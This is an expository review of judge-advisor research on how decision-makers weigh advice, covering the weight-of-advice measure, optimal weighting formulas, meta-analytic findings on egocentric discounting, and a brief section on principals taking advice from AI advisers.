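# How decision-makers weigh and discount advice: judge-advisor research and what it predicts about AI advisers

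## The judge-advisor experiment and how it measures advice-taking

Judge-advisor research is a branch of psychology that measures how far people change a judgment when they receive advice. In the standard experiment, the decision-maker (called the "judge" in research papers) makes a first judgment, sees an adviser's judgment and then makes a final one. The adviser may be a person, a group or a machine. Researchers use these three judgments to calculate the weight of advice, which is 0 if the decision-maker ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

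The best-known finding is that people give their own opinion more weight, and advice less, than accuracy warrants, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) summarises reviews which found that decision-makers move, on average, between a fifth and two-fifths of the way towards the advice. How to interpret that figure depends on the experiment behind it and on what the measure can detect.

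### Origins

Brehmer and Hagafors (1986), in *Use of experts in complex decision making*, proposed a way to study "staff work", in which a manager has to turn other people's opinions into one decision. Psychologists were already studying disagreement, in a tradition that Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, trace to Kenneth Hammond's 1965 theory of how parties who judge the same matter come to disagree and how they settle their disagreement. Brehmer had reviewed that research in 1976. An important difference is that in staff work one person makes the decision, so the parties do not have to agree.

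Sniezek and Buckley (1995) named the experiment in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017), they argued that existing research could not explain what happens when one person is responsible for a decision and another only gives an opinion. Research on groups mostly studied equal partners who discuss a problem and reach a joint answer, and research on individual judgment left other people out.

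These two founding papers reported inconsistent findings on whether leaders weight their staff members differently and whether the weights match each member's accuracy. *Antecedents of Leader Utilization of Staff Input in Decision-Making Teams*, a later experiment, examined whether the leader's experience and the staff members' reported confidence and past accuracy could explain the discrepancy.

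Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, suggested that people take advice to accept help, improve their judgment and share responsibility. Rebholz (2023) traces the usual formula for the weight of advice to their paper.

Conformity research is a separate tradition. In its most famous experiments, which Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s, a person heard a majority give a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line and then had to answer aloud in front of them. Asch wanted to know whether people would yield to social pressure and contradict what they could see. In a judge-advisor experiment, nobody watches the decision-maker answer. The decision-maker is uncertain and the advice usually contains real information, so changing one's mind is often sensible.

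### One trial, step by step

Løhre and Halkjelsvik treat the first study that Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published in 2000 as typical of the field.

1. Undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the year in which someone first discovered the Dead Sea scrolls.
2. For each question the experimenters then showed them another estimate as advice. The students received it whether they wanted it or not, and could not talk to the adviser.
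3. The students gave a final estimate for each question. They could keep their first answer, adopt the advice or settle on any other date.
4. The experimenters paid each student 12 shekels (about $3.60), plus 1 shekel for every estimate of better than average accuracy.

Other studies change parts of this routine. Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, distinguishes judgment tasks, in which decision-makers estimate a quantity such as a product's sales, from choice tasks, in which they pick one of several options. Some experimenters skip the first judgment and show the advice straight away. This saves time, but without that baseline, experimenters can't tell whether the advice influenced a final answer close to it or the decision-maker would have agreed anyway.

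Treffenstädt notes that in many studies the "adviser" is a series of numbers from a computer, or a set of answers that people gave in an earlier experiment without knowing that anyone would use them as advice. This lets experimenters control exactly how good the advice is and how far it lies from the first judgment.

### The weight of advice

For numerical judgments, researchers divide the distance that the decision-maker moved by the distance that he or she could have moved:

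weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, hears an adviser say 600 km, and settles on 460 km. The decision-maker moved 60 km of the 200 km between the first guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 60/200, or 0.3. The measure works the same way when the advice is below the first guess. If the advice were 300 km and the final answer 370 km, the weight would be −30/−100, again 0.3. The units cancel out, so researchers can compare a question about kilometres with one about years.

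Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, point out what the formula implies. Rearranged, it makes the final judgment a weighted average of the two earlier ones:

final judgment = weight × advice + (1 − weight) × initial judgment

In the example, 0.3 × 600 + 0.7 × 400 = 460. A weight of 0.5 means that the decision-maker gave both opinions equal influence. The weight measures only how far someone moved toward the advice. Whether 0.3 is too little depends on how accurate the decision-maker and the adviser are.

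Some answers produce weights outside the range of 0 to 1. A decision-maker who is advised 600 km and drops from 400 to 380 km has a weight of −0.1, and one who jumps to 640 km has a weight of 1.2. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, a review of the early literature, put such cases at perhaps under 5%. Researchers often trim these weights, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the advice equals the first judgment, the formula divides by zero, so researchers drop the case.

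Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a Norwegian television game show in which contestants estimate odd quantities, such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and may ask for advice three times. Contestants received advice on 147 judgments. In three of these, the advice matched the contestant's own estimate, so the weight of advice could not be calculated. Of the remaining 144 values, four were below 0 and six were above 1, about 7% in total.

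Trimming does little harm. If 5% of the values are out of range, the choice of replacement values between 0 and 1 can change the average by at most 0.05, which is too little to raise an average weight of 0.3 to the 0.5 of equal weighting. Leaving extreme values in is riskier. Someone who guesses 400 km, is advised 401 km and settles on 420 km has a weight of 20, and one such answer among a hundred adds about 0.2 to the average.

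### What the formula misses

The weight is generally unreliable when the advice lies close to the first judgment, because small shifts then change it a lot. A 10 km shift toward the advice gives a weight of 0.05 if the advice was 200 km away, but a weight of 1 if it was 10 km away. When the advice is that close, people who merely round their estimate or reconsider it on their own can appear to have taken the advice.

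The weight-of-advice formula also registers little or no effect when advice agrees with the decision-maker, though such advice can still have an influence. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, found that when a high-quality adviser largely agreed with people's initial opinion, their best guess hardly changed but their confidence rose significantly. Soll and colleagues therefore built another measure, which tracks the probabilities people assign to all the possible answers, not just their best guess. On that measure, people take more advice than researchers had suspected. A low weight of advice is therefore poor evidence that the advice had no influence, although this does not refute egocentric discounting, which concerns how far the estimate moves.

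Average weights can also be misleading. Suppose that of ten decision-makers, six keep their first answer, two move to the midpoint and two adopt the advice. The average weight is 0.3, though nobody moved 30% of the way. Real data often show a similar pattern, with clusters at 0, 0.5 and 1. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model advice-taking in two stages. The decision-maker first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise, each with some probability. Those who compromise then choose a weight between 0 and 1. The distinction matters in practice because something that raises the average weight may make everyone a little more receptive or persuade a few people to give up their own judgment entirely.

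Several researchers want to replace the ratio. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, accept that its arithmetic is simple but argue that it causes several measurement problems and ties researchers to one kind of experiment. They propose using regression on many final judgments together to estimate how strongly those judgments depend on the first judgments and on the advice. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) report in *The Methodology and Theory of Future Research on Advice-Based Decisions* that Julia Baines and Reeshad Dalal, a co-author of the 2006 review, also think the field relies too heavily on the weight of advice and similar formulas. Baines and Dalal favour polynomial regression, which can also detect curved relationships. The ratio is still the standard measure, and most published findings are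 expressed in it.

Choice tasks need another measure, because a person can't move partway from one option to another. Researchers usually count how often the final choice matches the advice. Treffenstädt warns that this is imprecise unless each person makes many decisions. With ten decisions, for example, the measure can only change in steps of a tenth. It also misses cases where someone keeps the same option but becomes less sure of it. According to Chang, Bonaccio and Dalal suggested combining changes of choice with changes in confidence. This problem has become more pressing with AI. Marques Mourato and Boidot, in *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior*, observe that recent studies of how specialists follow AI advice use the judge-advisor experiment with classification tasks, where the answer is a category.

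### What can vary

Bonaccio and Dalal organized the field's questions into an input-process-output model. The inputs are the conditions under which the advice arrives, and the process is the contact between the judge and the advisor. Both affect the output.

- **Input, the individuals:** the opinion that the decision-maker holds before the advice, his or her confidence in it, and what he or she knows about the adviser.
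- **Input, the arrangement between them:** whether there is one adviser or several, and whether the decision-maker asks for the advice or receives it regardless.
- **Input, the environment:** the type of task, and whether there is a reward for accuracy.
- **Process:** how the parties interact, from meeting in person, through partly concealed contact, to complete anonymity.
- **Output:** the weight of advice, and the decision-maker's accuracy and confidence afterwards.

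Most experiments keep the judge and advisor anonymous, so researchers have plenty of evidence on the inputs and little on the process.

Chang lists five types of advice that Dalal and Bonaccio distinguished in 2010: a recommendation for an option, a recommendation against one, neutral information about the options, guidance on how to decide, and emotional support. Decision-makers welcomed all five and responded best to neutral information. The usual trial offers only a recommendation for an option, given as a number with no explanation.

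### What the usual trial leaves out

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles from 2006 to 2020. About 82% reported laboratory experiments and 22% field data, with some reporting both. In the typical experiment, the participants are students or laypeople who work alone and decide within minutes. They do not know the adviser and do not expect to deal with them again, and a bad decision at worst reduces their payment at the end of the session.

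A real adviser can explain an estimate, answer questions about it or admit doubt. In the usual trial, decision-makers know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. Some of the discounting observed may therefore be a reaction to unexplained advice, and might not carry over to advisers who can argue for their estimates.

Advisers in these experiments also cannot respond when someone ignores them. Janet Sniezek and two colleagues complained in 2004 that research of this kind could never fully explain how the two parties affect each other. But Treffenstädt points out that the advisers in their own study wrote their advice in a separate room and had no further contact with the decision-makers. In 2017, he knew of no experiment before his own in which advisers could react. Harvey and Fischer had assumed that people avoid rejecting advice outright partly because the adviser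 may then stop offering it. If they were right, experiments in which people won't need the adviser again may understate how much they defer to a colleague whose advice they will need later.

Field research fills some of these gaps by following managers and chief executives who know their advisers, take months over a decision and risk their time, status and reputation. But it relies mostly on surveys and people's memories, and Løhre and Halkjelsvik note that it yields no figure comparable to the weight of advice. The game show they studied is a rare setting with both real stakes and such a figure. It has a public audience, advisers in the studio and prizes of up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000), but it lacks the controls of a laboratory.

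### An AI adviser and an obedient system

Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, distinguish advisory AI, which gives advice and leaves the decision to a person, from performative AI, which acts. One person may use both. A principal is the person or body on whose instructions an AI system acts, and an obedient system carries out those instructions without substituting its own judgment. A principal who hears an AI adviser and then instructs an obedient system is in the decision-maker's position, and the weight he or she gives the advice directly affects what the system does. If the principal first estimated 400, the adviser said 600 and the principal settled on 460, the system acts on 460, even if the right answer was 600.

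## How much weight advice deserves

For psychologists, the right weight to give advice is the one that brings final judgments closest to the truth, on average, over many questions. That weight depends on how accurate the decision-maker and the adviser are, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why the midpoint works

Suppose two cities are 500 km apart. One person guesses 440 km and another guesses 600 km, so their errors are 60 km and 100 km, or 80 km on average. The midpoint of the two guesses is 520 km, which is 20 km off. The errors partly cancel because one guess is too low and the other is too high. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll named this "bracketing" in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006).

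Now suppose the guesses are 540 km and 600 km. Both are too high, and the midpoint of 570 km is off by 70 km, exactly the average of the two errors (40 km and 100 km). The midpoint's error is therefore never larger than the average of the two people's errors, and it is smaller whenever their guesses bracket the truth. If the two people are equally accurate over a series of questions, each person's average error equals the average for the pair, so the midpoint is more accurate than either person even if their guesses bracket the truth only occasionally.

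On a single question, one of the two people may well be closer than the midpoint, as the person who guessed 540 km was, but the decision-maker usually can't tell in advance which one.

The size of the gain depends on error variance, which is the average squared error of someone whose estimates are not systematically too high or too low. If two people have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, the error in the average of their estimates is half the sum of their errors. Its variance is therefore (1 + 1)/4, or 0.5, and the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by about 29%.

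Larrick and Soll found that participants often wrongly thought the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the average person. They made this mistake less often when they saw or assumed more bracketing, where the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth.

### The best weight when one person is better

If the adviser is more accurate than the decision-maker, the midpoint gives the adviser too little influence. Economists solved this problem before psychologists took it up. In *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than 50 years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) credit Bates and Granger with working out the best weights for a pair of forecasts in 1969. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive the same result for a decision-maker and an adviser.

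Let d² be the decision-maker's error variance, a² the adviser's, and w the weight of advice. The final judgment is a weighted average of the two opinions, so its error is the same weighted average of their errors. If those errors are independent and neither person is biased, then:

final error variance = w²a² + (1 − w)²d²

Raising w increases the first term and shrinks the second. The total is smallest when the two effects balance, which happens at:

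best weight of advice = d² / (d² + a²)

If the decision-maker's error variance is 3 and the adviser's is 1, the advice deserves a weight of 3/4, or 75%. If the variances are equal, it deserves 50%. Bednarik and Schultze point out that under these assumptions the best weight is never exactly 0% or 100%, because even a poor independent estimate contains some information.

The formula also shows how much accuracy people lose by discounting advice. The table below uses a weight of 0.39, near the top of the range of averages reported in reviews of the experiments. Each entry is the final error variance, so lower is better.

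| How the decision-maker uses the advice | Equal (1 and 1) | Better adviser (3 and 1) | Far better adviser (9 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it (weight 0) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Discounts it (weight 0.39) | 0.52 | 1.27 | 3.50 |
| Averages (weight 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Adopts it (weight 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uses the best weight | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Discounting advice adds little error when the judge and advisor are equally accurate. If their errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, giving the advice a weight of 0.39 produces a final error variance of 0.39² + 0.61², or 0.52. The minimum is 0.50, reached with equal weights, so the typical error is only about 2% larger than it needs to be.

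With a far better adviser, the same weight gives a mean squared error of 0.39² × 1 + 0.61² × 9, or 3.50. That is much lower than the decision-maker's original 9.00, but averaging would have given 2.50, fully adopting the advice 1.00, and the best weight (0.9) 0.90. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is almost twice what it would be with the best weight.

The difference arises because a wrong weight increases the expected squared error by the square of its distance from the best weight, multiplied by the sum of the two error variances. For equals, a weight of 0.39 is 0.11 away from the best weight, which adds 0.11² × 2, or about 0.02. With the far better adviser, it is 0.51 away, which adds 0.51² × 10, or about 2.60. Small misses add little error because the distance is squared, a property researchers call the flat maximum.

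Discounting is sometimes right. A weight of 0.39 on advice is optimal if the adviser's error variance is about 1.6 times the decision-maker's. That weight also protects against bad advice, because it improves on the decision-maker's first judgment as long as the adviser's error variance is less than about four times the decision-maker's, while averaging helps only up to three times. A decision-maker with good reason to think an adviser is less accurate should therefore give the advice less than half the weight.

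### When the decision-maker does not know who is better

To calculate the best weight, a decision-maker must know the ratio of the two error variances, and people rarely know it. Two models concern what they should do without that knowledge.

Soll and Larrick proposed the first, the PAR model, in 2009. It compares averaging with choosing, in which the decision-maker either keeps their own estimate or adopts the advice whole. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, set out the three things that decide which is more accurate:

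- **Probability:** how likely the decision-maker is to spot the more accurate person.
- **Accuracy:** how much better that person is, measured as the ratio of the two people's average absolute errors.
- **Redundancy:** how much their information overlaps. The more it overlaps, the less often they bracket the truth.

Choosing one person's estimate beats averaging the two only if the better person is easy to identify, is clearly better, and tends to err in the same direction as the other. These conditions are demanding. Suppose one person's average error is 1.3 times the other's. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth on about 35% of questions or more, averaging beats choosing even when the decision-maker knows who is better. If the decision-maker can only guess who is better, the expected error from choosing is the average of the two people's errors, so averaging does better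 if their estimates ever fall on opposite sides of the truth.

Herzog and Hertwig applied the model to students who, in effect, advised themselves. The students answered 20 general-knowledge questions twice, then gave final answers after seeing both earlier ones. Those who simply answered twice bracketed the truth, with one answer too high and the other too low, on only 14% of questions. Even so, a typical student would have needed a 60% to 80% chance of picking the better set of answers for choosing to do as well as averaging. Other students, before answering again, had to assume that their first answer was wrong and think of reasons why. They bracketed the truth on just over a fifth of questions, and for them averaging would have beaten choosing even if they had always picked the better set. When two sets of estimates are about equally accurate, a little bracketing is enough to make averaging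 the better strategy.

The PAR model leaves out unequal weighting, although decision-makers often use it. Bednarik and Schultze's model adds it and lets the decision-maker misjudge the accuracy ratio. Let m be the adviser's error variance divided by the decision-maker's, so that m is below 1 when the adviser is better. A decision-maker who misjudges this ratio by a factor p acts as if it were p × m and gives the advice this weight:

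weight of advice = 1 / (1 + pm)

The decision-maker has the ratio right when p is 1 and overrates themselves when p is above 1. If p is 3 and the adviser is equally good, the decision-maker believes they are three times as accurate as the adviser and gives the advice a weight of 0.25. The final error variance is then 0.63, worse than the 0.50 they would get by averaging the two estimates.

When the adviser is far better, weighting beats averaging despite the same misjudgment. The decision-maker thinks the adviser is three times as accurate, when the true figure is nine, and so gives the advice a weight of 0.75. The final error variance is 1.13, compared with 2.50 from averaging and 1.00 from adopting the advice. Choosing does well here because the decision-maker only needs to know who is better, while weighting also requires knowing by how much.

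Under the model, a weight of 0.39 on advice is right when the adviser's error variance is about 1.6 times the decision-maker's. If the two variances are equal, a decision-maker who uses that weight has overrated their own accuracy relative to the adviser's by a factor of 1.6, which is an easy mistake to make. If the adviser's error variance is a ninth of theirs, they have overrated it by a factor of 14.

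#### The three-to-one threshold

Soll and Larrick's analysis suggests that people should average when differences in ability are small or hard to detect, and choose when they are large and obvious. Bednarik and Schultze calculated that choosing beats averaging once one person's error variance is more than three times the other's, which is a ratio of about 1.7 in typical error. Averaging gives a final error variance of (d² + a²)/4, and adopting the advice gives a². The two are equal when d² is three times a², as in the middle column of the table, where both are 1.00.

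Few people could say with confidence which side of that line an adviser falls on, and picking the wrong person greatly reduces accuracy. Bednarik and Schultze found that, in a wide range of situations, weighting by perceived accuracy beats switching between averaging the two estimates and choosing one. Weighting also holds up fairly well when accuracy is misjudged. If the decision-maker's typical error is one and a half times the adviser's, weighting beats averaging even when the decision-maker over- or underestimates the ratio of error variances by 50%.

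*Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) reports a related result for any number of independent, unbiased people. If each person's weight lies between an equal share and the best weight, the weighted average is more accurate than a simple average. So a decision-maker with a better adviser does not need to find the best weight, because giving the advice any weight between 0.5 and the best weight improves on the midpoint. A weight of 0.39 is too low to do so.

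Forecasters have reason to be sceptical of unequal weights. Wang and colleagues describe a "forecast combination puzzle", in which simple averages often beat sophisticated weighting schemes that should be better in theory. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data. Bednarik and Schultze reply that forecasters who combine many sources must estimate many weights, and the errors in those estimates add up, whereas a decision-maker with one adviser has only one ratio to estimate. This is a fair reply, but it only helps people who have some evidence about that ratio.

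Without such evidence, averaging is the sensible default. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be much better or much worse than the decision-maker, and the better of them has an error variance of 1 and the worse 9. Each person then has an expected error variance of 5, and the best weight is 0.5. Bednarik and Schultze recommend averaging for the typical experiment, in which the decision-maker and adviser come from the same population and neither has any valid information about who is better.

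### When both make the same mistakes

Two people who read the same newspaper or trained at the same school are likely to err in the same direction. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods.

To account for this, let r be the correlation between the two people's errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they move in perfect step. The standard deviations d and a are the square roots of the error variances. The final error variance gains a third term, 2w(1 − w)rda, and the best weight becomes:

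best weight of advice = (d² − rda) / (d² + a² − 2rda)

When two equally accurate people make correlated errors, the best weight on advice is still 0.5, but the advice improves accuracy less. If each person's error variance is 1 and their errors have correlation r, the average of their estimates has an error variance of (1 + r)/2. At a correlation of 0.6, averaging reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.8, compared with 0.5 if the errors were independent.

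Correlation also changes the best weight when the adviser and decision-maker differ in accuracy. Setting the formula equal to 1 gives r = a/d, the adviser's standard deviation divided by the decision-maker's. Once the correlation reaches this ratio, the decision-maker's own estimate adds nothing, and the best policy is to adopt the advice entirely. This threshold is lower when the adviser is more accurate. If the decision-maker's error variance is 9 and the adviser's is 1, the standard deviations are 3 and 1, so the threshold is 1/3. At that correlation, putting a weight of 0.39 on the advice gives a final error variance of 3.98, compared with 1.00 for adopting the advice.

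Above that point the best weight of advice is greater than 1, which means that the decision-maker's own estimate has a negative weight. If the correlation in the same example is 0.5, the best weight is about 1.07, so a decision-maker who guessed 400 km and hears 600 km should answer about 614 km. The answer is higher than the advice because the decision-maker's low guess suggests that the information they share with the adviser pulls estimates down, so the advice is probably a little too low as well.

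Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. In *Too similar to combine?*, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) conclude that this practice has merits but is not optimal. Someone taking advice gains little from allowing a negative weight. In the example, going beyond the advice lowers the error variance from 1.00 to 0.96, and the decision-maker must know the correlation to do it.

### When the adviser is biased

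Everything so far assumes that the adviser doesn't tend to err in one direction. Martini and Sprenger give an example of advisers who would. An environmentalist and an employee of a company that wants to develop a natural habitat will usually disagree about how much damage the development would do, even if both are honest and have the same information.

If the adviser's estimates are too high by a constant amount b, the adviser's average squared error rises from a² to a² + b². When the decision-maker is unbiased and the errors are otherwise independent, the best weight is:

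best weight of advice = d² / (d² + a² + b²)

The far better adviser in the earlier example has an error variance of 1, against the decision-maker's 9. If that adviser also has a bias of 3, the best weight on the advice falls from 0.90 to 0.47. A decision-maker who doesn't notice the bias and still uses 0.90 gets an average squared error of 8.19, barely better than the 9.00 from ignoring the advice. Bias is therefore a better reason than random error to discount a precise adviser.

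A decision-maker who knows the size of the bias does not need to discount the advice. They can subtract 3 from each piece of advice and give the corrected figure a weight of 0.90. But one piece of advice does not reveal a bias, so they need a series of the adviser's past estimates, along with the correct answers.

Changing the weight can't remove a bias that both people share. If both overestimate by 3, every weighted average of their opinions is also too high by 3, on average, so the best weight stays at 0.90. But opposite biases can cancel. If one person overestimates by 3 and the other underestimates by 3, the midpoint has no bias.

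### What the standard assumes

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) lists the assumptions behind Bates and Granger's weights: the forecasts are unbiased, the weights add up to one, and the aim is to minimise squared error. Squared error treats an estimate that is 10 too high as no worse than one that is 10 too low, though one is often more harmful than the other. For example, a hospital that orders too few vaccines may do more harm than one that orders too many. Wang and colleagues cite work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that the best weights depend strongly on this asymmetry.

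The quantity being estimated must also have a true value. The distance between two cities has one, and so do next year's sales, although nobody can check them yet. There may be no correct way for a city to divide its budget between parks and libraries. Without a correct answer there are no errors, so nobody can calculate an error variance or show that a decision-maker gave advice too little weight. Martini and Sprenger discuss models in which people weight each other's opinions by mutual respect, and consider these models better suited to questions without a correct answer than to factual ones.

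The standard also assumes that someone can know how accurate each person is. Experimenters can, because they choose questions with known answers and later compare everyone's estimates with the answers. Decision-makers must judge accuracy beforehand, often without any record of past performance. *Modeling Expertise in Group Decisions* notes that perceived expertise can differ from actual expertise. A weight can therefore be too low by the experimenter's calculation and still be reasonable given what the decision-maker knew.

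Finally, the formula uses one accuracy figure per person, but a person's knowledge varies from question to question. Someone who is usually poor at dates may know when the Berlin Wall fell, and is right to ignore an adviser who gets it wrong. A low weight on a single question is therefore weak evidence of egocentric discounting, and the case for it relies on averages over many questions and many people.

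## How far people discount advice

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) provides the most complete evidence on how far people discount advice. It combined 346 results from 129 samples, with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39, so people moved about two-fifths of the way towards the advice on average. Moving halfway would have been best if decision-makers and advisers were equally accurate.

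The average is precise (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), but individual results vary widely. Only 0.16% of the variation comes from chance differences in who took part, and the rest reflects real differences between studies and between conditions within them. Bailey and colleagues' reported variances imply a standard deviation of about 0.16, which would put roughly 95% of results between 0.07 and 0.71, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, and Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) still list egocentric discounting among the field's very robust findings in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*.

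The true average may also be a little lower than 0.39, which would mean that people discount advice slightly more than the published experiments suggest. Small studies that found low weights on advice seem to be missing from the literature, perhaps because nobody published them. One statistical check estimated that eight are missing, and a second also found significant bias.

### What people hear about the adviser

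What experimenters told participants about the adviser was the only factor with a clear effect of its own on the overall average. They might call the adviser an expert, a novice or another participant, or present the advice as the average of many earlier estimates. Bailey and colleagues sorted these descriptions into low, neutral and high quality.

| Description of the adviser | Average weight | Weight after adjusting for missing studies | Adviser's error variance at which the average weight would be best |
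|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 0.32 | 0.29 | 2.1 times the decision-maker's |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.7 times the decision-maker's |
| High quality | 0.48 | 0.41 | 1.1 times the decision-maker's |

The last column applies the formula for the best weight, assuming independent errors and no bias. A weight of 0.48 is best when the adviser is slightly less accurate than the decision-maker, so if the adviser was more accurate, people still gave the advice too little weight. A weight of 0.32 may be about right for a poor adviser. The meta-analysis doesn't show how far people were from the best weights, because Bailey and colleagues could code the advice's actual accuracy for only 35% of the results.

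The paper is inconsistent about whether people weight advice from low-quality and neutral advisers differently. Its main statistical model, which also accounts for question type and rewards for accuracy, shows a significant difference (p = 0.037). But in its discussion, the paper treats the two weights as the same, and explains this by saying that people worry more about bad advice from a neutral adviser than they value the good advice. The model's result is the better evidence, but it is weak, and only 24 samples included a low-quality adviser. The difference between neutral and high-quality advisers is much clearer (p < 0.001).

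When the description was neutral, people gave advice a weight of 35% on objective questions, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings of a service or stock forecasts. In one of the uncertain tasks, forecasting coffee sales, three samples of Dutch students gave advice average weights of 51%, 61% and 68%.

A subjective question may have no best weight for advice, so a weight of 55% doesn't show that people relied on the advice too much. The comparison is also between studies that differed in more than the type of question.

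### Age, gender and the limits of the sample

Bailey and colleagues found no evidence that age, gender or a country's individualism affects how much weight people give advice. The age result mostly applies to adults under 65, because only two studies included children or teenagers and only one included people over 65. In that study, older adults (72 on average) gave advice about rental prices a weight of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for students. The gender test is indirect because it compares samples with different shares of women, rather than women and men who did the same task.

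Decision-makers received the advice through a computer in 111 of the 129 samples and met their adviser face to face in only two. Bailey and colleagues began their literature search in February 2020 and finished collecting papers a year later, before chatbots were in common use. Their average is therefore not direct evidence of how people weigh a chatbot's advice.

### Choosing and averaging

Few people move 39% of the way toward the advice. Soll and Larrick (2009) examined individual answers and found that people chose one of the two estimates outright in nearly half of cases, usually their own, and settled near the midpoint in about a fifth. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reports that people in such studies typically adopted the advice less than 10% of the time. A graph of the weights is roughly W-shaped, with clusters at 0 (keeping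 one's own estimate), 0.5 (the midpoint) and 1 (adopting the advice).

Pálfi and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between the average and the individual answers. They asked 157 British general practitioners to estimate the risk of bowel cancer in 20 fictional patients, then showed them a cancer-risk algorithm's estimate. The average weight on the algorithm was 0.54, close to equal weighting, but the doctors ended up near the midpoint in only 12% of cases. They adopted the algorithm's estimate in 27% of cases and ignored it in 29%. Laziness is unlikely to explain why they ignored it, because doctors had to retype their own estimate to keep it.

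Two groups that give advice the same average weight can gain very different amounts of accuracy from it. Suppose decision-makers and advisers are equally accurate, with independent errors and an error variance of 1. If everyone gives the advice a weight of 0.39, the final error variance is 0.52. If 61% of people keep their own estimate and 39% adopt the advice, the average weight is still 0.39, but the error variance stays at 1.00 unless they can tell which estimate is better. This is because errors partly cancel only when people combine the two estimates.

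### The dual hurdle model

Himmelstein and Budescu designed their two-stage model of declining, adopting or compromising, called the dual hurdle model, for data of this shape. In the model, the average weight depends on three quantities:

average weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

Suppose 40% of people decline the advice, 10% adopt it fully, and 50% compromise, moving halfway toward it on average (a weight of 0.5). The average weight for the whole group is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.5, or 0.35. It would rise to 0.45 if a tenth of the group switched from declining to adopting, or if, without anyone switching, those who compromise moved 70% of the way on average instead of 50%. Someone comparing only the group averages couldn't tell which change had occurred.

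The model uses two separate regressions. The first estimates how a factor, such as the adviser's competence, affects the probabilities that people decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. The second estimates how the same factor affects how much weight people who compromise give the advice. A factor can affect which response people choose without affecting this weight, or the reverse.

In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented at a 2026 conference, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied this model to more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But studies and individuals differed greatly, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

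These results are compatible with Soll and Larrick's. Helmer and colleagues count any weight between 0 and 1 as a compromise, whereas Soll and Larrick's figure of a fifth covers only answers near the midpoint. A person who moves 10% of the way towards the advice has compromised by the first definition but gains little of the benefit of averaging.

### The distance between advice and first opinion

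The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their first estimate. In experiments Ilan Yaniv published in 2004, participants gave less weight to more distant advice. Yaniv sorted the advice into three groups (near, intermediate and far), so he couldn't see whether the weight varied within each group.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, examined the gap between estimate and advice in finer steps. In the first of their six experiments, 27 students estimated 60 distances between European capitals. They believed their adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier study, but a computer produced the advice by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by 5% to 75%. A student who guessed 1,000 km on two questions might see advice of 1,050 km on one and 400 km on the other.

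Students gave little weight to advice very near their own estimates. The weight rose steeply as the distance grew, then declined slowly. Students ignored the nearest advice about 80% of the time. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people treat a close enough estimate as practically the same as their own and see no reason to change. Near advice still made students more confident in their answers, but in the first experiment this gain disappeared once the advice was about 35% to 40% away.

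Later experiments found the same curve for calorie estimates and for historical dates. Yaniv had also asked about historical dates, so his three broad groups are probably why he missed the drop for very near advice. The curve was flatter when students thought their adviser had ranked only 78th, because they gave that adviser less weight to begin with.

People can give distant advice less weight and still move further towards it. Someone who gives a weight of 0.4 to advice 100 km from their own estimate moves 40 km, while someone who gives 0.3 to advice 300 km away moves 90 km. Distinguishing the weight from the shift helps to separate two theories. Social judgment theory, which psychologists developed to explain attitude change, holds that people reject views too far from their own, so the shift should shrink when advice is very distant. A simpler stimulus-response model predicts that the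 shift keeps growing with distance, perhaps at a slower rate.

The simpler model did better in all six experiments, even when the advice differed from the first estimate by as much as 150%. The doctors in the study by Pálfi and colleagues behaved similarly. For each extra percentage point between their estimate and the algorithm's, they shifted their estimate about 0.67 points further towards the algorithm's on average, and slightly less when the gap was large.

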